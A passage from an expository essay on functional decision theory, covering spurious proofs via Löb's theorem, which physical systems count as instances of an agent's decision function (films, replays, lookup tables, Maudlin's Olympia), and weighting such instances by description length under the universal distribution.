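4. So arithmetic proves that if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent takes the $5, and so the agent does.

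The agent can complete this argument only if it knows enough about the order of its own search to establish step 3. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2012) constructed a related case in which a second program gives the agent a valid proof that makes it choose 5 over 10. This could also happen by accident. If the better option involves a long calculation, the genuine proof may be longer than the spurious one, and an agent that tries short proofs first would be misled.

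Nesov proposed a remedy called *playing chicken with the universe*. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its formal system proves that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because the agent would take the action and make the proven statement false. In Newcomb's problem, the 2011 post shows that the system then proves a payoff of $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, and no other payoff for either. If it also proved a different payoff for one box, say $42, it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and the rule excludes such a proof.

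The rule also blocks fitted mappings. Suppose the formal system can prove what the rock's final condition is and that the mapping labels it "cooperate". If the system could also prove that the label matches the agent's output, it could prove that the agent cooperates and so doesn't defect. A sound system can't prove that the agent doesn't defect if the agent plays chicken. The label may match the output, but the agent can't use the match in its reasoning.

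The remedy has drawbacks. The 2011 agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether any given statement is provable. An ordinary program has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and nothing in the world program determines what the limit should be. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for one simple class of agents, only playing chicken or an equivalent search order guarantees the best result. But Benson-Tilsen dislikes that the agent deliberately limits its self-knowledge, and doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

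Another idea is to give every action a small random chance of being taken, so that no action is provably impossible. Slepnev objects that this works only if all the agent's copies use the same random source. To arrange that, someone would have to specify where the copies are, so the approach would again need a list of instances.

### Coincidental agreement

Playing chicken works because it restricts what is provable. Requiring only that the agent's conditionals be true wouldn't be enough, as a commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post shows with a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. Suppose an adviser tells the agent that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and if it takes action 2 it will get 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, but the agent gets 995 less than action 1 would have yielded.

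Agreement between two players can mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a machine that cooperates whatever she does, and she in fact cooperates. The machine's output then equals hers. If she relied on this, she would expect the machine to defect if she did, so she would cooperate and get $1,000,000 when defecting would have earned her $1,001,000.

To avoid this mistake, she can require that the agreement follow from how the two systems work, without using her actual output as a premise. The machine's wiring shows that it cooperates, but inferring that it agrees with her also requires knowing what she does. The predictor in the program above meets the requirement, since its agreement with her follows from the code while her output is still unknown. An accidental duplicate of her in a distant galaxy also meets it, because the duplicate's agreement with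 her follows from its structure, even though its existence is a coincidence.

This requirement makes the result depend on what the agent can prove. No general method can decide whether two programs always give the same output, so an agent may fail to recognize a copy whose code looks very different from its own and defect against it. Proofs are also hard to find outside symmetric games. In the discussion of the 2011 model, one participant called the prisoner's dilemma trivial when the programs and payoffs are identical, moderately difficult when the programs differ, and very difficult when the payoffs differ.

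Partial agreement is harder still to handle. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a change in the agent's output should affect an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or one that relies on an imperfect model of the agent. The outputs sometimes differ, so there may be no proof that they match. The agent would then need to assign probabilities to statements that logic already settles, and Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory theory of how to do this.

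## Recordings, replays and lookup tables

The scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's display shows that a thing can depend on a function's output without implementing the function. Records of an agent's decisions raise the same issue. Suppose that she cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and consider five things that also end in "cooperate":

1. a film of her deciding;
2. a forced replay, in which someone logs every state her brain goes through and then puts a machine with the same parts into each of those states in turn;
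3. a fresh run, in which that machine starts from the same input and continues without the log;
4. a compiled table, which someone makes by running her decision function on many inputs in advance and storing the outputs;
5. a random table, in which someone fills in the outputs by tossing coins and they all happen to be right.

### Films and forced replays

The note written by Yudkowsky and Soares's scribe would still depend on the sum even if it outlasted both her and the calculator. But if she always wrote the same number out of habit, whatever the display showed, her note could be correct without depending on the sum.

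A film is like the scribe's note. Painting over one frame doesn't change the next, so the film doesn't satisfy the strong conditionals. Chalmers says a videotape of his life might go through the same states he did but wouldn't be a cognitive system. Still, if the agent's function had returned "defect", the film would have shown her defecting.

A forced replay is harder to classify because it uses parts that could compute. In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), Gidon, Aru and Larkum simulated one with five model neurons and two input nodes connected to a light sensor. Green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates only one node, and only one neuron fires. They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light, then replayed the recordings with a simulated voltage clamp, which injects current whenever a neuron departs from its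 recorded voltage. With the clamp on, all five neurons fired as they had under green light, even when the light was red.

If the light is green during the replay, the neurons do by themselves what the clamp would have made them do, so the clamp doesn't alter their activity. But they would no longer respond differently to red light, so by a counterfactual standard they have stopped performing the original computation. Gidon and colleagues think this is a problem for the view that consciousness arises from computation, because the neural activity hasn't changed.

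This case isn't a problem for the covariation test. Suppose the neurons belong to an agent and the recording is of her earlier decision on the same input. If her function's output had been different, both the recording and the neurons' own activity would have been different, and the clamp still wouldn't have altered that activity. Switching the clamp on changes only what would happen with other inputs.

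### Block's conversation machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has to get through an hour of typed conversation with a judge:

1. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so only finitely many strings of sentences are possible.
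2. A huge team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

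Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He doesn't require human-like thinking, and he allows that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's conversation itself, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

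Neither view settles how Aunt Bertha should play a prisoner's dilemma against the machine. Block mentions a variant in which the programmers use a psychological theory to work out exactly what she would say. If the theory is accurate, they would have stored "defect" if her decision function had returned "defect". She should therefore cooperate with the machine, however stupid it is. In the original version, the programmers only imagine reasonable replies and the machine chooses among them at random, so its answer depends much less on hers.

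Another of Block's examples makes the same distinction between skill and dependence. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His moves are not evidence that he is good at chess, but we can predict his next move against one grandmaster by predicting what the other will play.

A compiled table implements the agent's function if only the outputs matter, because it gives the right output for every input it covers, including inputs that nobody ever enters. If an instance has to share the agent's algorithm, the table doesn't qualify, because it looks up an answer that the agent reaches by deliberating. A functional decision theorist can leave open whether the table qualifies, since its answer depends on the agent's function either way.

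### Where a table came from

Programmers often use lookup tables, such as one with 10,000 entries that stores the product of any two numbers from 1 to 100 (Yudkowsky 2008, *GAZP vs. GLUT*). With a vocabulary of 850 words, a table of all conversations of twenty ten-word remarks would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. A table that replaced a human brain wouldn't fit in the universe, but philosophers imagine one and ask whether it would be conscious.

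Yudkowsky asks how such a table came to have the right entries, since nearly all possible tables would produce gibberish. He considers three possible origins:

- If someone computed the entries from a description of a brain, the table is like a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness because a conscious person is at the other end.
- If someone filled a vast bin with random tables and picked out one that talks like a human being, whatever did the picking was probably conscious.
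- If someone picked that table by pure chance, Yudkowsky thinks it isn't conscious. The only explanation for its entries is that a philosopher has stipulated them.

He concludes that if we trace talk about consciousness back to its source, we generally find consciousness, though not always inside the thing that is talking.

A table's origin also matters for choice. In the first case, each entry depends on the function that produced it. In the second, none of the tables in the bin depends on the agent's function, but if someone picks a table because it matches that function, which table ends up on the predictor's desk does depend on it. In the third, nothing about the table depends on the agent's function.

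A compiled lookup table and a random one could be physically identical. If implementation depends only on what an object is like now, either both tables implement the agent's function or neither does. But in a prisoner's dilemma, she should cooperate with the compiled table and defect against the random one. Suppose the random table happens to say "cooperate". Cooperating then gets her $1,000,000 against either table, while defecting gets her $1,000 against the compiled table and $1,001,000 against the random one.

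| | Does it implement her decision function? | Does it depend on the function's output? |
|---|---|---|
| **Film** | No | Yes, because the camera recorded what she did |
| **Forced replay** | No, because each state comes from the log | Yes, because the log records what she did |
| **Fresh run** | Yes | Yes |
| **Compiled table** | Yes, if matching outputs are enough | Yes, because running the function produced the entries |
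| **Random table** | Yes, if matching outputs are enough | No |

The random table is a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, which says that any two systems computing the same function both depend on that function. If matching outputs are enough to compute a function, the table computes the agent's function, but its entries would have been the same whatever her function returned. The match between its outputs and hers is like the shared color of the two pink calculators in their example. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the table doesn't really compute the function, or they could define dependence directly by what would have been different if the function had returned something else.

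We can tell in advance from an accidental duplicate's structure that it will agree with the agent, but we can learn whether the random table agrees with her only by comparing its entry with her choice.

An agent who doesn't know where a table came from can compare its entries with her own choices. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody compiled it from her decision function, and that otherwise each entry was the toss of a fair coin. If the table then matches her on twenty choices between two options, the odds that it was compiled rise by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, to about even. Cooperating is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.001, since it gains her $999,000 if the table is compiled and costs her $1,000 if it isn't. The matches are weaker evidence if somebody might have compiled the table from another person, because many people would make the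 same easy choices. They are also weaker if somebody picked the table because it matched those twenty choices, since the next entry could still be a coin toss.

### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, looks for the laziest machine that could still run a given program. He starts with a machine called Klara, which stores its data in a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Suppose that the program gives Klara a toothache when it runs on certain data. Maudlin builds another machine, Olympia, to run the same program on the same data:

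1. He puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them on this run. If Klara visits a trough twice, he puts a trough at each place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
2. He adds an arm that moves along the row once, filling and emptying the troughs just as Klara would. By itself, the arm would do this whatever the troughs contained.
3. Beside each trough he puts a copy of Klara, with a block between its gears that freezes it at the step Klara had reached there. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the trough contained the wrong data, the float would move and pull out the block, and that copy would take over from the arm.

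With the original data, no float moves, the copies of Klara stay still, and the arm carries out every step. But the copies ensure that Olympia would respond correctly to any other data, so Olympia runs the program.

Now Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without letting it touch them. If a float pulled out a block, the gears would jam against the metal. Olympia therefore no longer runs the program, although everything happens exactly as before with the original data.

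He uses this to argue that three claims can't all be true:

- Running a certain program on certain data is enough to produce a given experience.
- Nothing can have that experience without running some nontrivial program.
- Whether a system has an experience at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

By the first claim, Olympia has a toothache before Maudlin adds the metal. Without working copies of Klara, the arm isn't running any nontrivial program, so by the second claim Olympia has no toothache afterwards. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by the third claim the metal can't change whether Olympia has a toothache. Maudlin keeps the third claim and concludes that running a program isn't enough to have a mind.

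Maudlin's argument isn't a triviality argument. *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* points out that he assumes counterfactual requirements prevent programs from running everywhere. Not everyone accepts his third claim. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) note in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, also counts inactive parts.

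An agent who plays a game against Olympia doesn't have to settle this dispute. Suppose the program is the agent's decision function and the data describe her situation. To build an arm that does what Klara would do, Maudlin has to know how the program runs on those data. If the program's output had been different, he would have built the arm differently. So Olympia's answer depends on the agent's decision function whether or not the metal is there, and the metal would affect the answer only if someone gave Olympia different data.

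If the arm matched Klara only by luck, Olympia would be like the random table. The copies of Klara would still satisfy the strong conditionals, so Olympia would run the program by Maudlin's definition. But with the original data, Olympia's answer would come from the arm and wouldn't depend on the agent's function.

### A predictor who has only a recording

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the agent only from a film. On Monday, the predictor films the agent choosing between one box and two. This is a rehearsal, so the agent doesn't keep any money. Overnight, a drug erases the agent's memory of the day. (The drug comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Anthropic decision theory* discusses.) On Tuesday, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the film shows the agent taking only that box. The agent knows the whole arrangement but has the same information on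 both days, so she can't tell which day it is.

In the framework of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent's program receives the same input on Monday and Tuesday, so a single output determines both choices. If that output is "one box", the film shows her taking one box and she gets $1,000,000 on Tuesday. If it is "two boxes", she gets $1,000. She should take one box because the film depends on her function, even though the film doesn't implement that function.

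A causal agent treats her choice on the other day as fixed. If she is sure that it is Tuesday, she takes both boxes. If she assigns probability p to it being Monday, taking one box has an expected gain of $1,000,000 × p, from filling Tuesday's box, and an expected cost of $1,000 × (1 − p). So as long as she cares about what she gets on Tuesday, she takes one box if p is more than about 0.001.

Now suppose that the boxes are red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and that the agent knows this. The film then shows her decision in a slightly different situation, and her function has a separate output for each color:

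| Red boxes, Monday (filmed) | Blue boxes, Tuesday (paid) | She receives |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $0 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy. The best policy here is to take one box when the boxes are red and both when they are blue. The film depends on what her function returns for red boxes, but not on what it returns for blue ones.

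If her function ignores the color of the boxes, the two situations are the same for her and only the first and last rows are possible. She may also be unsure whether the filmed situation matched the present one. If the probability that it did is r by her estimate, she expects to gain $999,000 × r and lose $1,000 × (1 − r) by taking one box, so she should take one box if r is above 0.001.

### Whether the agent might be the replay

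The agent who can't tell Monday from Tuesday has to consider that she may be in the rehearsal. She makes a decision in the rehearsal, so it isn't a replay. The same is true of the runs used to compile a lookup table. Yudkowsky points out that compiling a table from a human brain would mean creating an enormous number of people, some of them in extreme pain. A causal agent whose predictor uses a compiled table might therefore wonder whether she is in one of the compiling runs, and might take one box for that reason, as Neal suggests for simulations.

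If Maudlin is right that experience depends only on present physical activity, a forced replay that puts an agent's neurons through the same activity as a decision would feel to her exactly like deciding. Nothing in her experience could then show her that she wasn't in a replay. But if experience requires the right counterfactuals, a forced replay produces no experience, so anyone who wonders whether she is in one can be sure that she isn't.

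Even if a replayed agent has experiences, it isn't clear that she makes choices. Each of her states comes from the log, so her reasoning doesn't cause her actions. A replay in which the clamp injects no current is an exception, because the neurons still drive one another.

The possibility of being in a replay also makes little difference to what an agent should do. Suppose the replay happens after the predictor has filled the box, and nobody acts on the replay's result. If a causal agent gives probability q to being in the replay, she still expects to gain $1,000 × (1 − q) by taking both boxes. A functional agent doesn't need to know whether she is in the original run or the replay, because the same output of her function determines what happens in both.

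The replay could matter to either agent if she cares about the experiences in it. Suppose that taking both boxes involves an electric shock, and that someone will replay whatever she does a thousand times. If the shock is also felt in each replay, the functional agent has to count a thousand extra shocks against taking both boxes. So does a causal agent who knows that she is in the original run, since her choice causes what goes into the log.

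## Weighting candidate instances by the complexity of the interpretation

Most of the tests so far give a yes-or-no answer. This is a drawback in MacAskill's series of Newcomb problems, where a tiny physical change at some point reverses the advice. Some people who work on observers and minds prefer to give a candidate less weight the longer the description needed to find the computation in it. A laptop needs a fairly short description, because a few rules about voltages cover its whole memory, while Searle's wall might need a list that assigns a meaning to every molecule at every moment.

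### The universal distribution

To turn length into weight, we need a standard way of describing things. We can use a universal machine, which can run any program, and choose each bit of its input by tossing a fair coin. The *universal distribution* assigns a string x the probability that the tosses produce a program that prints x.

A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the shortest programs for x contribute most to its weight. The weight of x is therefore about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros might need only 50 bits, because "print 0 a million times" is a short instruction. A record of a million coin tosses nearly always needs about a million bits.

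Wei Dai applied this distribution to observers before turning to updateless decision theory. The wiki entry *UDASSA* traces the idea to Dai's posts on the mailing list everything-list, where Finney (2005) summarized it in *UD + ASSA*. UDASSA stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". An *observer-moment* is a stretch of one observer's experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Under the assumption, you treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with probabilities given by the universal distribution.

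Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that observers like us get most of their weight from programs with two parts:

1. W bits that generate a world from its laws; and
2. L bits that locate the observer in that world and print the observer's state.

The weight is then about 2 to the power −(W + L). Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, arrived at the same view and argued that this is the shortest route, because writing out a brain's contents directly would take far more bits than stating some simple laws and pointing to the brain. Two candidates in the same world share the first part, so only L distinguishes them. (The same distribution can also compare whole universes.)

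Suppose the world program takes 500 bits, locating the agent's twin takes another 300, and locating her computation in a rock would take another 320 instead. The twin's weight is 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the rock's is 2⁻⁸²⁰, so the twin counts 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times as much.

In the case of the rock and the $2,000,000 prize, the agent might count her twin in full and the rock at this discount. Defecting would then be worth $1,000 + $2,000,000 ÷ 1,048,576, or about $1,002, against $1,000,000 for cooperating. So she cooperates, but a prize above about $1.05 trillion would make her defect. Finney points out that the number of copies also matters on this view, so a million rocks with programs of 320 bits each would weigh about as much as the twin.

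### A short mapping for a rock

A discount of 20 bits is small, and one might hope that real rocks would be discounted far more. They are if the Putnam-style mapping is written out as a table. If the function runs for a million steps and each state takes 1,000 bits to write down, the table takes a billion bits.

But nobody has to write out the table. A much shorter program gives the same mapping:

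1. Look at the rock's condition and work out how long it has been there since noon.
2. Run the decision function from its starting state for the corresponding number of steps.
3. Report the state that the function has reached.

If a program for the function and its starting state takes 10,000 bits, and reading the time off the rock takes 200, the rock's mapping takes 10,200. The mapping from the twin's neural activity to the states of the function could easily take 30,000 bits. The rock would then receive 2¹⁹⁸⁰⁰ times as much weight as the twin.

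Software can need a long mapping as well. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a forum post on an argument about consciousness, explains that we have to read logic gates off the electronics, machine code off the gates, a programming language off the machine code, and finally the program, with each layer adding to the length. (SI is Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions with the universal distribution.) A short general theory of implementation would cover all the layers at once, and the post's author suspects that one exists but knows of no worked-out version. So weighting by length still requires an account of implementation, because without one we can't say how long the mappings for ordinary computers are.

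Christiano's point about brains seems to help only if the rock's mapping has to contain the lifetime of memories that a real person's decision function depends on. The world program already produces these memories by running history, so the mapping could copy them. It could find the agent's brain at noon, read the function and its starting state from there, and then use the rock to keep time. This adds only the bits needed to find the rock and read the time. If that takes 200 bits, the rock's weight is about 10⁻⁶⁰ of the twin's, which is negligible for ordinary stakes but still absurdly large for something that contributes only the time.

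The rock does even better if the mapping can use the agent's function without adding to the mapping's complexity. This rule would be natural for an agent who already has the function and wants to know where else it runs. The rock would then need only the 200 bits for reading the time, while the agent's twin would still need the full mapping from neurons.

### Aaronson's waterfall

The length of a mapping's description doesn't measure how much computation the mapping does. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2011) considers that computation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. His example is a waterfall whose laws take each starting state to a different final state. Suppose that s₁, s₂ and s₃ lead to t₁, t₂ and t₃, and that we number the starting states 1, 2 and 3. If we label the final states 3, 1 and 2, the waterfall "computes" the function that takes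 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. With enough states and suitable labels, we could say in the same way that it plays chess.

Aaronson argues that to play chess using a waterfall, we would need an efficient procedure that turns a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall, and another that turns the final state into a good move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that these procedures would solve the chess problem themselves. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. Nobody has proved this, but unlike Searle's argument, it doesn't depend on how an observer interprets the waterfall.

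One might object that Aaronson has assumed a reasonable notation for the waterfall's states, and that another notation could have the good move built in. He replies that every computational problem comes with a notation for its inputs and outputs. If we wrote each whole number as a list of its prime factors, factoring would be trivial, but nobody would conclude that factoring is easy. Similarly, simulating a waterfall in a notation that requires solving chess involves more than simulating the waterfall.

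Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. It isn't enough to require that a polynomial-time program could use a problem's answers to solve every other problem in P. Every problem in P meets this condition, because the program can ignore the answers and do all the work itself. Computer scientists usually fix this by limiting the program to very little working memory, proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that a claimed equivalence between playing chess and simulating a waterfall is empty unless we can demonstrate it with a method too weak to solve either problem. By this standard, the polynomial-time limit that Wolpert and Korbel suggested for encodings is too generous whenever the decision function itself runs in polynomial time.

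One way to include the mapping's running time in the weight is to add bits to its complexity, for example one bit for each doubling of the running time. A mapping that runs for a billion steps would then get about 30 extra bits, which cuts its weight by a factor of about a billion. The penalty shouldn't apply to the world program. Simulating a universe takes far longer than running one agent's decision function, so if the penalty did apply, the program with the lowest total complexity would leave out the universe altogether.

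The other way is to compare the work needed with and without the physical system, and count only what the system contributes. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes 10,000 single-digit products, while typing them into a calculator and copying the answer takes about 400 steps, so the calculator saves most of the work. The rock does not save any. This seems the better remedy, since it addresses the fault directly and doesn't require converting between bits and seconds.

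Even so, an agent can't use it to work out what depends on her, because a random table whose entries all happen to be right saves as much work as a compiled one.

### Mallah's criteria for counting

Another approach sets strict conditions for a candidate to count at all and then gives each one that passes an equal weight. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, wanted to derive the probabilities of quantum measurements by counting the computations that amount to observers. He sets five requirements:

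1. A mapping, which may vary with time, takes physical states to states of the automaton.
2. Physical law makes the automaton's rules hold for every starting state that the mapping covers.
3. The system really starts in a state that maps to the computation's starting state.
4. The system has a correct mathematical description with labeled parts, such as positions in space.
5. The mapping respects those labels and keeps the automaton's components independent.

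The first three resemble Chalmers's account. The last two deal with the false implementation that his account still allows, in which every region records what all the regions contained. Mallah's test counts components as independent if we can't work out the value of any one from the physical variables behind the others. Chalmers's ever-growing system fails this test because we can work out the contents of all the regions from any one of them. The test may be too strict as it stands, because when a computer backs up a value in a second memory cell, we can also work out one cell's value from the other.

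The rule about labels prevents a simple clock from being counted as a system with many variables. Suppose 16 lamps stand in a line with only one lit, and the light moves one place at each step. We could call lamp 7 "row 2, column 3" and claim to have two variables. With a longer line, we could claim as many variables as we liked, behaving in any way we chose. Mallah forbids this because each lamp has only one label, its place in the line. If the lamps stood in a four-by-four grid, row and column would count as separate variables, since shuffling the columns wouldn't change which row is lit.

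Mallah also addresses some of the cases from the previous section, concluding that a machine that replays the right states without checking them implements nothing of interest. A table implements the automaton if it gives the next state at every step, but not if it skips ahead to the result.

Counting every valid mapping as a separate computation would also let one machine count many times. Suppose that each switch in a computer can take any whole value from −21 to 21, but the machine's switches all sit at +s or −s for some fixed size s. A mapping that treats the sign as a bit must cover size s, but it can include or leave out each of the other 20 sizes, so there are 2²⁰ valid mappings, or about a million. Mallah remarks that a brain built from such switches could demand the voting rights of a whole population. He therefore counts mappings separately only if they are independent. On one version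 of this rule, it must be possible to start each computation in any of its states, whatever states the others start in. The million mappings all depend on the same signs, so they count as one computation.

### Weighing minds found in physics

Oesterheld and Brian Tomasik have used weights for an ethical purpose. If someone wants to satisfy preferences wherever they exist, she has to know which physical things have preferences and what those preferences are. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, works with cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells that change by fixed rules. Nothing in such a world comes labeled as an agent. For any structure s, he treats each possible goal u as a hypothesis about what s is for, and applies Bayes' theorem:

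P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) ÷ P(s).

P(u) is higher for simpler goals u, as in the universal distribution. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted u would have picked the structure s. The welfare of s is the average of how well history satisfies each goal, weighted by P(u | s). Total welfare is the sum of the welfare of every structure, including rocks, at every time.

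One hypothesis about a thermostat is that it is for keeping the room at 20 degrees, and another is that it is for making every molecule in the room move exactly as it does. If the second goal takes 20 more bits to state, it starts out about a million times less probable. Even if it made the thermostat's structure 1,000 times more likely, it would still be about 1,000 times less probable after accounting for that structure. If no interesting goal explains an object, most of the weight should go to goals that are indifferent between all outcomes, so the object should add almost nothing to the choice between those outcomes.

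Tomasik weighs interpretations of a physical system by their simplicity, by how reliably they fit the system, and by whether they would still fit if the system had been in other states. Adding such factors brings back the trade-off between fit and simplicity that researchers face with neural networks, and there is no agreed rule for how much simplicity to give up for a better fit.

Oesterheld acknowledges that his probabilities are ultimately subjective. He also notes that P(s | u) requires a theory of rational choice, which is hard to supply while causal and evidential decision theorists disagree. An ethicist might pick one theory and continue, but a decision theorist who used these weights to find an agent's instances would be arguing in a circle, because the weights already assume a theory of rational choice.

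### Dependence, probability and welfare

A commenter on Christiano's post asked, "Probabilities of what?" Christiano answered that he cares about experiences and wants a distribution over them to which he can apply his preferences. Other people might want a weight for other purposes, and a single number may not suit them all. The agent might have an accidental duplicate in a distant galaxy, with a locating program 20 bits longer than hers.

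If the weight is the strength of dependence between her choice and the duplicate's, she sets that strength at about one in a million. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then has an expected gain of $999,000 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 95 cents, and an expected cost of almost $1,000. So she defects against a duplicate that reasons exactly as she does, which is a mistake. Any measure that scores the candidate in isolation risks the same mistake. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can give by the length of its description. A rock scores 0 and a giant lookup table scores nearly 0. That score may be fair as a measure of the table's intelligence, but a table compiled from the agent's function still gives the same answer she does.

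A weight can also serve as the probability of being a given instance. On Dai's original view, an agent who can't tell whether she is the person on Earth or the duplicate would be almost certain that she is on Earth. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent who might be the predictor's simulation takes one box only if the odds that she is the simulation are better than 1 to 1,000. If the simulation's locating program is ten bits longer than her own, the odds are 1 to 1,024, so she takes both boxes. A functional agent takes one box regardless of these odds. Dai gave up this approach to reasoning about observers in favor of updateless decision theory.

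The remaining use of the weights is to decide how much an instance's welfare counts. Suppose the agent can spare either herself or the duplicate a toothache. Counting the duplicate's toothache at a millionth of her own looks arbitrary, because the two would feel exactly alike. The discount is more reasonable for a rock, because the extra bits there reflect how contrived an interpretation must be to find a toothache in the rock at all.

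### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but between any two universal machines it differs by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. This is why Finney calls the distribution universal. The Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* entry makes the same point about sampling observers, saying that the odds under a rival method can differ from the universal odds only by a factor that depends on how complicated that method is.

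The constant can easily exceed 20 bits. A language with a built-in command for reading the time off a rock might make the rock's program 30 bits shorter. The rock would then get 1,024 times the twin's weight, instead of about a millionth of it. A commenter on Christiano's post complained that the constant leaves enough room to fit almost any observed laws of physics, and Christiano admitted that he had no idea how to choose a notion of complexity. Larger differences are less sensitive to the choice of language. A language could shorten a billion-bit table to a few bits only by having the table built in, and describing that language in any ordinary one would then take about a billion bits.

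Aaronson discusses a similar worry about Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which in Aaronson's version means green before 2030 and blue afterwards. In a language with "grue" as a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is simpler than "all emeralds are green". He compares this to a programming language that lacks multiplication but has a command for 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer would define multiplication once and then forget the strange command. He doesn't think an analysis of language can explain why some concepts suit the world better than others.

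No program can compute K for every string, either. Approximations, which Finney thinks are good enough, give only upper bounds on K. A 300-bit program for the twin proves that she needs at most 300 bits, but proving that the rock needs at least 320 would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that run so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever print anything. An agent can therefore rarely prove that a candidate's weight is as low as she hopes, although she may discover that it is higher than she thought.

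### Thick computers and distant places

Christiano welcomes the odd result that splitting a computer into two working copies leaves the total weight unchanged. A computer whose wires are two atoms thick could be split down the middle into two working computers. If a program of L bits located the original, locating either half takes one more bit to specify which half it is. Each half then weighs 2^−(L + 1), so together they weigh 2^−L, the same as the original. This makes it unnecessary to decide at what moment one observer became two. But Christiano gives up the principle that it doesn't matter what a mind runs on, since a thick computer counts for more than a thin one running the same program.

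Under Mallah's rule, by contrast, the two layers presumably count as one implementation as long as they can't hold different values, and as two once they can. The total doubles at that point, a jump of the kind Christiano avoids. Neither result should affect a Newcomb problem, because what the predictor puts in the box depends on the simulation's answer, not on the thickness of the wires.

Location can also have odd effects on the weighting. One commenter asked whether a program may identify a person by a landmark, such as by being the nearest person to some enormous black hole. If so, moving could increase the weight assigned to her.

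A natural repair is to separate the bits that locate a system from the bits that specify how to interpret it, and to penalize only the interpretation. The duplicate in the distant galaxy then weighs as much as a twin in the next room, and the rock is still penalized for its contrived mapping. But without the location bits, the total may no longer be finite. In an infinite universe with infinitely many duplicates, equal weights add up to infinity, whereas on Christiano's view each further duplicate takes more bits to locate and the sum stays below 1. Probabilities and totals of welfare require a finite sum, but an agent who only wants to know whether one particular twin will choose as she does doesn't need one.

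## Instances relative to the agent's model of the world

An agent who wonders whether a twin will choose as she does can only go by what she believes about the twin. This suggests a reply to MacAskill's objection that nothing settles which physical processes run her algorithm:

1. An agent decides by consulting her world-model, which represents some things as depending on her decision function and others as independent of it.
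2. Functional decision theory ranks her possible outputs given those dependences.
3. So the theory gives her definite advice if her world-model is definite, even if there is no observer-independent fact about what implements her function.

On this view, a process is an instance only relative to an agent's model of the world. A rock is an instance for an agent if and only if her model links it to her output.

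### Hypotheticals as tools

In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of deliberation, an agent has a world-model M, which may be a set of intuitions, a probability distribution or a neural network. For each action open to her, she alters M to get a *hypothetical*, a picture of how the world might look if she took that action. She then takes the action whose hypothetical has the highest expected value. Evidential, causal and functional theorists disagree only about what M should contain and how to alter it. Yudkowsky and Soares call hypotheticals "decision-theoretic instruments constructed from beliefs" and compare them to notes on scratch paper. They don't regard them as possible worlds that exist apart from the agent. When the agent sets the variable for a predictor to a new value, she changes her model and not the predictor itself.

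They also rely on James Joyce's theorem that an agent whose preferences and conditional judgments satisfy certain axioms maximizes expected value relative to some view of what each act would bring about. The axioms don't determine that view. Functional theorists also require it to respect logical constraints as well as causal ones.

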